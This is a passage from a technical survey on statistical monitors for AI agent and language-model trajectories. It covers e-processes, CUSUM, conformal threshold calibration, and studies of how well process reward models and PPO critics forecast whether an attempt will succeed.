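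The running likelihood ratio is the standard example. The crude monitor from the last section flags 10% of good steps and 40% of bad ones, so a flagged step multiplies the ratio by 4 and an unflagged step multiplies it by 2/3. On a good trajectory the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected ratio stays at 1.

Ville's inequality limits how often such evidence can mislead. If $M_t$ is an e-process and $P_0$ is probability on good trajectories, then

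$$P_0\left(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

For the proof, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and that this happens on a share $p$ of good trajectories. The expected wealth is then at least $p/\alpha$, but it is also at most one, so $p \le \alpha$. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces both the inequality and the betting interpretation to Jean Ville's work of 1939. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single time chosen in advance, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's result as its extension to all times at once.

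For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 20, and three flags in a row take the crude monitor past that to 64. This rule interrupts at most 5% of good trajectories, whether the monitor makes 120 checks or a million, which a 5% error rate per check would not guarantee. The steps do not have to be independent, as long as each factor averages at most one given everything before it.

### Why the real rate is usually lower

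Ville's threshold has to hold for every e-process, so for any particular one it tends to be too strict. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly, for e-processes whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. With a threshold $b$ and $N$ steps,

$$1 = b\,P_0(\text{alarm by step } N) + O + D + R$$

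The overshoot $O$ is the average amount by which the evidence exceeds $b$ at the alarm, counting trajectories without an alarm as zero. $D$ is the expected loss from worse-than-fair bets before any alarm. $R$ is the average evidence left on trajectories without an alarm, counting the others as zero. None of the three can be negative, so the false-alarm rate is at most $1/b$ and falls further below it as they grow.

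On short trajectories, $R$ can make up almost all of the total. If the crude monitor watches three-step trajectories with a threshold of 20, only three flags in a row raise an alarm, which happens on 0.1% of good trajectories. The first term is then 0.02, the overshoot is 0.001 × 44 = 0.044, $D$ is zero and $R$ is 0.936. When the evidence is a likelihood ratio, $R$ is also the probability of missing a bad trajectory, so the power is only 6.4%. With a threshold of 10, any two flags would raise an alarm. The power would rise to 35%, and the false-alarm rate would be 2.8%, still within the 5% limit.

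Lowering the threshold this way requires a limit on the length, because without one Ville's inequality guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 10% at a threshold of 10. It also requires knowing how the evidence behaves on good trajectories. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) run the e-process on a set of good trajectories, record its highest value on each, and use a high quantile of those values as the threshold in place of $1/\alpha$. They apply this to a test that looks for a watermark in a language model's text as the text arrives. The same method works for scores that are not e-processes, as described below.

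### Restarting the evidence

An error that starts at token 60 is as hard for this gambler to catch as it is for the SPRT, because the gambler loses its money on the good tokens before it. When the crude monitor scores every token, the 59 good tokens lower the log-ratio by 13.3 nats on average. The log-ratio then has to rise 16.3 nats to reach ln 20, which takes about 53 bad tokens at 0.31 nats each.

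CUSUM avoids this by restarting. Written with likelihood ratios $L_t$ instead of their logarithms, it is

$$M_t = L_t \cdot \max(M_{t-1},\, 1)$$

Taking the maximum restores the gambler's wealth to one whenever it falls below one. With unlimited top-ups, the wealth will eventually reach any target by luck, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, worked out what does apply. Suppose that a new gambler arrives at every step with one unit of money. By step $t$ the gamblers have brought in $t$ units between them, so on good output their expected total wealth is at most $t$, and at any stopping time $\tau$

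$$E_0[M_\tau] \le E_0[\tau]$$

An e-detector is any nonnegative process $M$ with $E_0[M_T] \le E_0[T]$ for every stopping time $T$. The gamblers' total wealth, which is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, is an e-detector. CUSUM is the wealth of the richest gambler, so it can't exceed the total and is an e-detector too. If $T$ is the time when an e-detector first reaches $b$, then $M_T \ge b$, so $b \le E_0[M_T] \le E_0[T]$ and the average run length is at least $b$. Setting $b = e^h$ gives the guarantee of $e^h$ tokens for CUSUM with a threshold of $h$ on the log scale, even when the scores are dependent.

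An average run length alone is a weak promise about any one trajectory. A rule that raised an alarm at the first token of half of all good texts, and at token 20,000 of the rest, would have an average run length of about 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that a threshold on an e-detector can't behave like this, because

$$P_0(T \le t) \le \frac{t}{b}$$

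If no output is longer than 120 tokens, $b = 2{,}400$ therefore guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per trajectory. The logarithm of 2,400 is 7.8, compared with 3.0 for Ville's threshold of 20. The difference, ln 120, is the extra evidence required because the trouble could begin at any of the 120 tokens. Even with this higher threshold, the crude monitor in the example above would need only about 25 bad tokens after token 60, instead of 53.

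For outputs of unlimited length, Shin and colleagues suggest giving the gamblers smaller stakes that add up to at most one, so that Ville's inequality applies again to their total wealth. For example, the gambler who arrives at step $j$ could start with $1/(j(j+1))$. The one who arrives at token 60 would then start with 1/3,660 and need 11.2 nats to reach 20. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the onset time, so no finite limit on the delay holds for every possible onset.

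### From a value estimate to an e-process

To forecast how an attempt will end, the null hypothesis has to be that it will succeed. Let $V_t$ be the exact probability of success given the whole prefix, and $V_0$ the probability before the first step. Then the e-process is

$$M_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{V_0}{1-V_0}$$

This is the likelihood ratio from the last section, comparing failures with successes, and it starts at one. To see that its expected value stays there among successful attempts, consider one step. Given the prefix, the next step $x$ has probability $p(x)$ and changes the chance of success to $V_{t+1}(x)$. Among the attempts that will succeed, step $x$ has probability $p(x)V_{t+1}(x)/V_t$, so steps that help are more common there. The expected odds of failure after the step are

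$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)\,V_{t+1}(x)}{V_t}\cdot\frac{1-V_{t+1}(x)}{V_{t+1}(x)} = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,(1-V_{t+1}(x))}{V_t} = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}$$

The last equality holds because an exact forecast is the average of the forecasts that may follow it. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale, and the forecast $V_t$ is a Doob martingale as defined in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020). If some next steps make success impossible, successful attempts never take them, so the expected odds fall slightly, but Ville's inequality still holds.

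For instance, suppose the chance of success is 0.7 and the next step will move it to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. The odds of failure are now 3/7, or 0.43. Of the attempts that will succeed, on average 9/14 move to 0.9, where the odds are 0.11, and 5/14 move to 0.5, where the odds are 1. The average odds for these attempts are still 0.43.

Ville's threshold can now be written as a level for the value estimate. The monitor raises an alarm when

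$$V_t \le \frac{\alpha V_0}{\alpha V_0 + 1 - V_0}$$

With $V_0 = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ the level is 0.035/0.335, or about 0.10.

| Chance of success at the start | Alarm level for a 5% rate | Alarm level for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.104 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.310 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.832 | 0.497 |

Stopping attempts when their chance of success falls to about 10% can give a false-alarm rate of 5%, because that rate is a share of all the attempts that would have succeeded, including those never stopped. Suppose 1,000 attempts each start with a value, or chance of success, of 0.7, and that the value moves in small steps and ends at one or zero because the finished work reveals whether it succeeded. About 335 attempts will at some point fall to 0.104. Of these, 10.4%, or 35, would have recovered, which is 5% of the 700 attempts that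 succeed when nobody stops them. The other 300 alarms are correct and include every failure. An exact value estimate would thus catch all failures at any false-alarm rate, and the choice of rate would determine only how early it catches them.

The starting probability $V_0$ can be set for the particular task or for the whole mix of tasks. If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts overall and the monitor uses $V_0 = 0.7$ for every task, the alarm level is always 0.104. The coding agent has a 10% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug, so it would always set off the alarm before its first action. The 5% guarantee would still hold across all tasks, but the monitor would stop every attempt at this kind of bug, including those that would have succeeded. With $V_0 = 0.1$, the alarm level for this kind of bug is 0.006, and the guarantee holds separately for that kind of task. The monitor would then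 let nearly all of these attempts run until they had clearly failed.

### Why probability calibration is not enough

A score can have perfect probability calibration at every step and still break the guarantee.

Part of the problem is that the threshold ignores the base rate of success. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for turning verifier scores into alarms, gives an example with a single check. A verifier gives a score of 0.005 to 99% of trajectories and 0.5 to the rest, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. A designer who wants at most 1% false alarms rejects every trajectory that scores 0.01 or less. Only about 1 in 100 trajectories succeeds, and half of those successes score 0.005, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%. The formula above accounts for the base rate by including $V_0$, which here would put the alarm level near 0.0001.

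Repeated checks cause a separate failure, even when the base rate is known. Suppose that half of all trajectories are good and that the score after each step depends only on whether the crude monitor flagged that step. A good trajectory has a 10% chance of a flag at each step and a bad one has a 40% chance, so the calibrated score is 0.2 after a flag and 0.6 otherwise. By the formula, an alarm level of 0.2 should limit false alarms to 25% of good trajectories. But if flags are independent, 88% of good trajectories are flagged at least once within 20 steps, and each of those raises a false alarm.

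That score is calibrated but keeps no record of earlier flags. It drops to 0.2 after a flag and returns to 0.6 at the next step, whatever came before. Its expected next value differs from its current value, so it isn't a martingale. Combining all the flags so far by Bayes' rule would make it one. The guarantee can therefore hold without using the whole prefix, provided the estimate is exact given some growing record, such as all the scores so far. Sadhuka and colleagues build their statistic this way, training one small classifier per step to estimate the odds of failure from the sequence of verifier scores up to that step.

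A learned estimate of the probability of success will not be exact, and the false-alarm guarantee is most sensitive to errors at low values, where the data are thinnest. Estimating 0.05 when the truth is 0.10 raises the odds of failure from 9 to 19, which more than doubles the evidence. With $V_0 = 0.7$ and a target false-alarm rate of 3%, the alarm level is 0.065, so this error would stop an attempt that the monitor should have let continue. Few good trajectories reach such low values, so errors there are hard to notice in an overall measure of calibration.

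### Setting the threshold on good trajectories

Held-out data can restore the false-alarm guarantee even when the learned score is inexact. A single score past a fixed threshold triggers an alarm, so each trajectory can be summarized by its worst score, meaning its highest risk estimate or lowest value estimate. The worst score already reflects the trajectory's length and the correlation between neighbouring scores, so neither needs to be handled separately.

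Suppose that a designer has $n$ good trajectories that played no part in training the score, and that higher scores mean more risk. Sort the worst scores from lowest to highest as $Z_{(1)}, \dots, Z_{(n)}$ and set the threshold at

$$c = Z_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The monitor raises an alarm when a score is strictly above $c$. If a new good trajectory comes from the same source, its worst score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it lands above the $k$-th place with probability at most $\alpha$. With 99 good trajectories and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95, and four of the 99 would have set off the alarm.

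This is a special case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced to limit the average of any bounded loss that can only fall as a system becomes more cautious. For false alarms, let $\hat R(c)$ be the share of the held-out good trajectories that cross threshold $c$. The rule is to take the lowest $c$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(c) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

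The extra $1/(n+1)$ comes from assuming that the next trajectory will be a false alarm. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) proves that the general method can be improved without further assumptions. The improvement can only be small for false alarms, because their rate is already within $1/(n+1)$ of $\alpha$ when no two worst scores are equal.

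The guarantee requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, which excludes some natural targets. The false-alarm rate qualifies because raising the threshold can only remove false alarms. The share of alarms that are wrong can rise or fall, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by any amount on such losses. A designer can instead limit misses by using the worst scores of bad trajectories, but a single threshold may not meet both that limit and the one on false alarms.

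Setting a separate threshold at each step is also valid but much less efficient. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on an image generator that refines each picture in 18 steps and sometimes reproduces a training image. For a 5% false-alarm rate, separate thresholds allow each step only 1/18 of the 5%, so they require at least 359 good trajectories, compared with 19 for the worst-score method. The measured false-alarm rate was about 2% with separate thresholds, well below the allowed 5%, and 4.4% or 5.0% with the worst-score method, depending on the score used. Both methods caught more than 99% of the copied images, and with one of the two scores the worst-score method caught them noticeably earlier.

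A threshold can vary from step to step without splitting the false-alarm budget. Ding and colleagues fix the shape of the boundary in advance, divide each score by the boundary's height at that step, and then calibrate the highest ratio. If the boundary is very low at a step where good trajectories have ordinary scores, the calibration will raise the entire boundary to compensate.

### A guarantee on average, or with high probability

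The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of calibration trajectories the designer might have collected. The threshold from any one set may have a true false-alarm rate above or below that average. In the example with 99 good trajectories, the true rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. With 19 trajectories, the threshold is the highest of their worst scores, and the true rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

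A designer who will set the threshold once and use it for months may want a stronger guarantee. The high-probability version requires the true false-alarm rate to be at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration data. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the rate can then exceed $\alpha$ only if the calibration set is a bad one.

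Sadhuka and colleagues again set the threshold at one of the sorted worst scores, $Z_{(k)}$, but with the smallest $k$ for which

$$P\left(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\, 1-\alpha) \ge k\right) \le \delta$$

The threshold is too low only if $Z_{(k)}$ falls below the true $1-\alpha$ quantile, which requires at least $k$ of the $n$ worst scores to fall below that quantile. Each score does so with probability at most $1-\alpha$, so the binomial formula bounds the chance that at least $k$ do.

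Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, reach the same kind of guarantee through confidence bounds. For each threshold they compute an upper bound $U(c)$ that the true false-alarm rate exceeds with probability at most $\delta$, and they choose the lowest threshold from which $U$ stays below $\alpha$. A simple bound of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

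$$U(c) = \hat R(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The choice of bound greatly affects how much data is needed. At $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, if no good trajectory crosses the threshold, Hoeffding's bound requires 600 good trajectories and the exact binomial calculation requires 59. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact calculation when the loss is binary, as it is for a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues use a tighter combined bound for their single-threshold monitor, and it also requires 59 when there are no crossings.

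The table shows how many good calibration trajectories may cross the threshold at a target rate of 5%. The last column gives the average true false-alarm rate under the 95% guarantee, assuming no two worst scores are equal.

| Good trajectories | Crossings allowed, guarantee on average | Crossings allowed, 95% confidence | Average true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no finite threshold | – |
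| 59 | 2 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 99 | 4 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 3.9% |

The added confidence reduces power, since a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1.7% misses bad trajectories that a monitor at 5% would catch. More data narrows the gap between the two rates.

### How many good trajectories it takes

The most cautious finite threshold is the highest worst score in the calibration set. It is too low only if all $n$ worst scores fall below the true quantile, which has probability at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ gives

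$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With fewer trajectories than this, the only threshold that carries the guarantee is infinite, and the monitor never raises an alarm.

| Target false-alarm rate | On average | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These are minimums, and a monitor calibrated with exactly 59 trajectories takes its threshold from the single highest-scoring one. If that trajectory is a failure mislabelled as a success, the threshold may be so high that the monitor misses most failures.

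Only good trajectories count, so an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten needs about 590 attempts to supply 59. The high-probability guarantee also requires the good trajectories to be independent, as Gao emphasises, and ten successful attempts at one task are closer to one observation than to ten. On one benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent good cases, too few even for a 10% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, and declined to set a threshold. The guarantee on average relies on the ranking argument, which requires only exchangeability, a weaker condition meaning that the order of the trajectories carries no information.

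### Conditions and gaps

All of these thresholds depend on the assumption that good trajectories in deployment resemble those in the calibration set. New kinds of task, a new model version or a change in tools can each break that assumption, and thresholds have failed on new data in practice. Longer trajectories alone can raise the false-alarm rate. If a threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate on 20-step trajectories, and each step has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the rate rises to 22.6% on 100-step trajectories. An exact e-process with Ville's threshold would avoid this problem because its guarantee covers any length.

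The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. If a monitor scored each trajectory with one random number, calibration would still limit its false-alarm rate to 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of the bad trajectories. The monitor's power to detect bad trajectories depends on the score and on how the monitor combines successive values. Among all e-processes, the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm on bad trajectories, so it is a natural statistic to estimate and then calibrate, even when no exact e-process is available.

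An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users or tasks. If 90% of good trajectories come from ordinary tasks with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the other 10% come from unusual tasks with a 41% rate, the overall rate is 5%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% for each group, with 95% confidence, requires a separate calibration set for each, so ten groups need at least 590 good trajectories in total.

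Each high-probability guarantee covers one threshold from one calibration set. A team that recalibrates after each of 20 model updates, with fresh data and $\delta = 0.05$ each time, could have a 64% chance that at least one threshold has a false-alarm rate above its target. Comparing monitors on the calibration data has a similar effect, because the one that looks best may have a low threshold by chance. A team that wants to use the same data to choose among ten monitors can divide $\delta$ by ten, which raises the minimum number of good trajectories needed for a 5% false-alarm rate from 59 to 104.

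## Measurements of how well value and risk scores predict the ending

Calibrating on held-out data can keep false alarms at a chosen rate for any score, even a random one, but only an informative score will detect failures better than chance. Researchers have tested value estimates by comparing them with the success rates of real continuations. Most of these tests use mathematics problems, because software can easily check thousands of final answers.

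### Measuring the true value of a prefix

Researchers estimate the true value of a prefix by sampling continuations and counting how many succeed, as they do when making training data for value estimates. A precise estimate requires many continuations. If the true probability of success is one half, 128 continuations give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 2,500.

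In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem and ran eight continuations from the end of every step. They compared the success rates of these continuations with the scores of process reward models (PRMs), using two standard measures of error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The outcome is usually coded 1 or 0, but Park and colleagues used the measured success rate. Expected calibration error groups similar predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the mean success rate in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

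Here is a small made-up example with four prefixes:

| Prefix | Value estimate | Successes in 8 continuations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6 (0.75) | 0.0225 |
| B | 0.9 | 4 (0.50) | 0.1600 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 (0.50) | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 (0.00) | 0.2500 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.108. For the calibration error, A and B form one bin with an average prediction of 0.9 and an average success rate of 0.625, a gap of 0.275. C and D form a second bin with a gap of 0.25, so the calibration error is about 0.26.

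A constant score of 0.44, the average success rate of the four prefixes, would do better on both measures, with a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.074. But it could not rank A above D, so no threshold on it would separate good attempts from bad ones. Low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a score will make a good monitor. Sampling noise also limits how low the Brier score can go. With eight continuations per prefix, even an exact value estimate would have an average squared error of about 0.03 on prefixes with a 50% chance of success.

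### Process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, then the strongest small open PRM on a standard benchmark, on solutions by six language models. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is much harder. The PRM's errors were mostly overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one of the six, overestimates made up 97% of the squared error on AIME.

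The table gives the expected calibration error before and after the correction that the researchers propose.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
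| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

On MATH500, the overestimation is worst for the weaker models. One reason is that a PRM receives the problem and the steps so far but not which model is writing them, so it cannot lower its score for a weaker model. On AIME, the errors are largest for the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although one of them, R1-Qwen-7B, solved more of the problems than any other model.

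Park and colleagues used PRM scores to choose how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64. The uncorrected scores were so inflated on MATH500 that every model got only about one attempt per problem. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 23% of the problems, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts and the PRM picked the best. With corrected scores, it solved 46% with 36% fewer attempts than always making 64.

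The researchers corrected the scores with quantile regression, fine-tuning the PRM to output the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability instead of a single number. For the 10th percentile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which gives a cautious lower estimate. Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression, generally failed on AIME. They map each score to one corrected score, regardless of the problem. If a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 70% chance of success on a textbook exercise and a 10% chance on an olympiad problem, no such mapping can be right for both.

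The corrected figures for AIME make the PRM look better calibrated than it is. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems, so a constant score of zero would also have an error of about 0.004. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error falls to 0.08 when bins are weighted by size, but only from 0.46 to 0.40 when they are weighted equally. Most of its prefixes have almost no chance of leading to a correct answer, and the corrected PRM gives them low scores, but the scores in some of the sparser bins are still far off.

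In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) tried a more flexible correction based on conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. They used it to turn the PRM's raw scores into a distribution of success rates that depends on the PRM's internal activations. A designer can then choose any percentile of that distribution. A higher percentile never gives a lower success rate, which isn't guaranteed when percentiles are fitted separately.

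With the same Qwen PRM, this method reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME. Large errors remained, though. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the calibration error fell from 0.77 to 0.42. (These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the uncorrected errors of the same PRM also differ between the two papers.)

With an older PRM, Math-Shepherd, the correction made predictions on AIME worse, raising the Brier score by 52% on average. For R1-Qwen-7B the score went from 0.17 to 0.47, nearly all of it overestimation. A simple form of quantile regression did even worse. With a third PRM, ReasonEval, the transport method raised the error for Qwen-2.5-7B on both sets of problems. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to PRMs that rank prefixes poorly and to differences between the training and test problems. They fitted the correction on MATH problems,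 where R1-Qwen-7B succeeds about three times in four, and applied it to AIME, where the model succeeds about one time in seven.

PRMs trained to judge whether steps are correct can also mispredict success. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) point out in *From Correctness to Utility* that a valid step can leave a solution fragile, while an incomplete one may contain the key idea. They trained a model on the gain from a prefix, which is the solver's success rate with the prefix minus its success rate from scratch. The coding agent whose chance of success stays at 0.1 has a low value throughout but a gain of zero, because starting again would be no better.

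One experiment used the scores to guide beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring unfinished solutions and drops the rest. On Chinese college entrance problems, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guided by a process reward model (PRM) trained on step correctness fell from 59% with 4 candidates to 42% with 100. A wider search finds more prefixes that the PRM overrates. With the gain-based model, accuracy rose from 61% to 71% over the same increase in candidates. The PRM and the gain-based model also had different training data, so the training target may not explain the whole difference. A model trained to estimate value on the same solutions as the gain-based model also improved, from 57% to 65%.

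### What the errors do to an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm at a fixed threshold, overestimating the chance of success delays alarms and sometimes prevents them, while underestimating it causes more false alarms. For an agent that starts with a 70% chance of success, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 0.104. If every value estimate is too high by 1.5 in log-odds, so that an even chance appears as 0.82, the alarm comes only when the true chance has fallen to 0.025. The false-alarm rate drops to about 1%, but every correct alarm comes later, and an attempt that ends before its score reaches the threshold sets off no alarm. If the estimates are too low by the same amount, the monitor stops attempts that still have a 34% chance of success, and the false-alarm rate can reach 22%. An error of $d$ in log-odds divides the permitted false-alarm rate by $e^d$ if the estimates are too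 high and multiplies it by $e^d$ if they are too low.

A uniform error like this does no harm if the designer sets the threshold on held-out data, because the threshold shifts with the scores, but PRM errors are not uniform. For R1-Qwen-7B, the calibration error of about 0.5 on AIME implies an average score of roughly 0.65 for attempts that succeed 14% of the time. A threshold set on successful attempts at easier problems would miss many of these failures. The monitor would meet its target false-alarm rate on the easier problems but be least sensitive on the hard ones, where most failures occur.

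### Value estimates from reinforcement learning

Some language models come with a value estimate. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, a second network called the critic learns to predict the final reward from each prefix. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the critic's output is a value estimate. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) proposes using a critic this way for models that predict numbers, with a reward designed so that the critic's value follows the size of the model's error.

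Critics are better at comparing whole responses than at tracking changes in value within one. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the estimates of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's critic with success rates from repeated continuations. The success rate often jumped within a response while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat. As training continued, the critic became better at separating right responses from wrong ones, but its estimates varied less within each response.

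Part of the explanation is in the training loss. Every token in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. The average squared error over the response therefore splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (\text{average estimate} - R)^2 + \text{variance of the estimates}$$

The variance term penalises any change in the estimate within the response. If a failed response had a true value of 0.8 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, estimates that matched those values exactly would have a loss of 0.325, while a flat estimate of 0.45 would have a loss of 0.2025. With unlimited data, a flexible critic would still do best by predicting the true values, because successful responses would penalise the flat estimate. In practice, neighbouring prefixes are almost identical and push the critic in almost the same direction, which flattens its estimates further. Training the critic on only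 three well-separated positions per response reduced its error by 36% when the response was 30% complete, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

A change detector depends on the direction of each change in value, which critics also estimate poorly. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a worked answer that correctly reached sin²*x* = 0 but then stated that *x* = 0 was the only solution. The success rate of continuations fell by 99 percentage points after that claim, while the critic's estimate rose by 4. Over many such intervals, the critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, compared with about 50% for guessing.

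The TPPO method builds the value estimate as a running sum in log-odds, so that each position contributes one increment. In exact form these increments are the log-likelihood ratios that an SPRT or CUSUM would add up. With the language model held fixed, this raised directional accuracy from 50.7% to 52.7%. Leaving out the intervals where the measured change was smaller than its sampling error raised it only to 53.9%, so noise in the measured success rates does not explain most of the failure. A CUSUM on changes in these estimates would mostly be adding up noise, even though a threshold on their level might still separate good responses from bad ones. (Coding agents show a similar gap between comparing tasks and comparing attempts at one task.)

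Critics may also react to an error too late. In preliminary experiments, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the critic's value did not fall at the mistake that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting the final outcome rather than the correctness of the current step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake that ruins the answer lowers the true chance of success as soon as the model writes it, so an exact value estimate would fall at that point.

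### How much a single token matters

The smallest change that a monitor could detect is the choice of one token. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this choice affects the success rate on 500 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each problem, they picked a position where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token. They then ran 128 continuations from each candidate token to which the model assigned a probability of at least 1%. The success rates of the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than about 14 points in a tenth of the cases.

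Much of that gap could be sampling error. If all five candidates had an even chance of success, the highest and lowest rates measured from 128 continuations each would still differ by about 10 points on average. A probe could partly predict the candidates' order on problems left out of its training, which is better evidence that the differences are real. For pairs at least 8 points apart, the best probe ranked the better candidate higher 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for probes trained on shuffled values. The 58.7% is probably a little high because it is the best result among many combinations of layer and probe size.

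The signal was strong enough to improve the model's answers slightly. On 100 new problems, a probe chose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions. The success rate of continuations from there rose from 50.2% to 54.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.6 to 8.3 points). Choosing at random among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%.

These effects are small for a monitor. A fall from 50% to 43% changes the log-odds by about 0.3, a tenth of the change of 3 required for an e-process to raise an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. Triggering an alarm would take either many poor choices in a row or one of the rare forks where the value falls sharply, such as the claim about sin²*x*.

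### Running out of tokens as a third ending

A value estimate treats every attempt as a success or a failure, but an attempt can also reach its token limit without an answer. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, asked Qwen3-8B for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated a remainder, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

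They model these endings with competing risks, a method from medical statistics for patients who may die of one of several causes. At every token, an unfinished response has one rate of finishing correctly and another of finishing incorrectly. From these rates they compute the probability $F_1(t)$ of a right answer by token $t$, the probability $F_2(t)$ of a wrong one, and the probability $S(t)$ that the response is still unfinished, which together add up to one. Responses that reach the limit count as unfinished, not wrong, because nobody knows how they would have ended.

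These probabilities also give a forecast for a response that is still running. If it is unfinished at token $t$ and the limit is $C$, its chance of finishing correctly in time is

$$\frac{F_1(C)-F_1(t)}{S(t)}$$

Suppose that by token 2,000, 60% of responses have ended correctly, 20% have ended incorrectly and 20% are unfinished, and that 68% end correctly by the token limit. A new response has a 68% chance of ending correctly. One that is still running at token 2,000 has a 40% chance, because 8 of the remaining 20 percentage points end correctly. The value therefore falls by 28 points even if the monitor uses only the token count and ignores the text. A learned score should be credited with detecting bad reasoning only if it beats a forecast based on the token count alone.

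Jiang and colleagues fitted the model to 1,400 MATH questions and tested it on another 1,387. Each of ten language models gave ten responses to every question. For all ten, the rate of correct finishes rose early and then declined. For some, including both Qwen3 models, the rate of wrong finishes eventually exceeded it, so their late answers were more likely to be wrong than right. Weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while several stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens. An operator might restart in the first case and allow more tokens in the second, but a single estimate of failure does not distinguish them.

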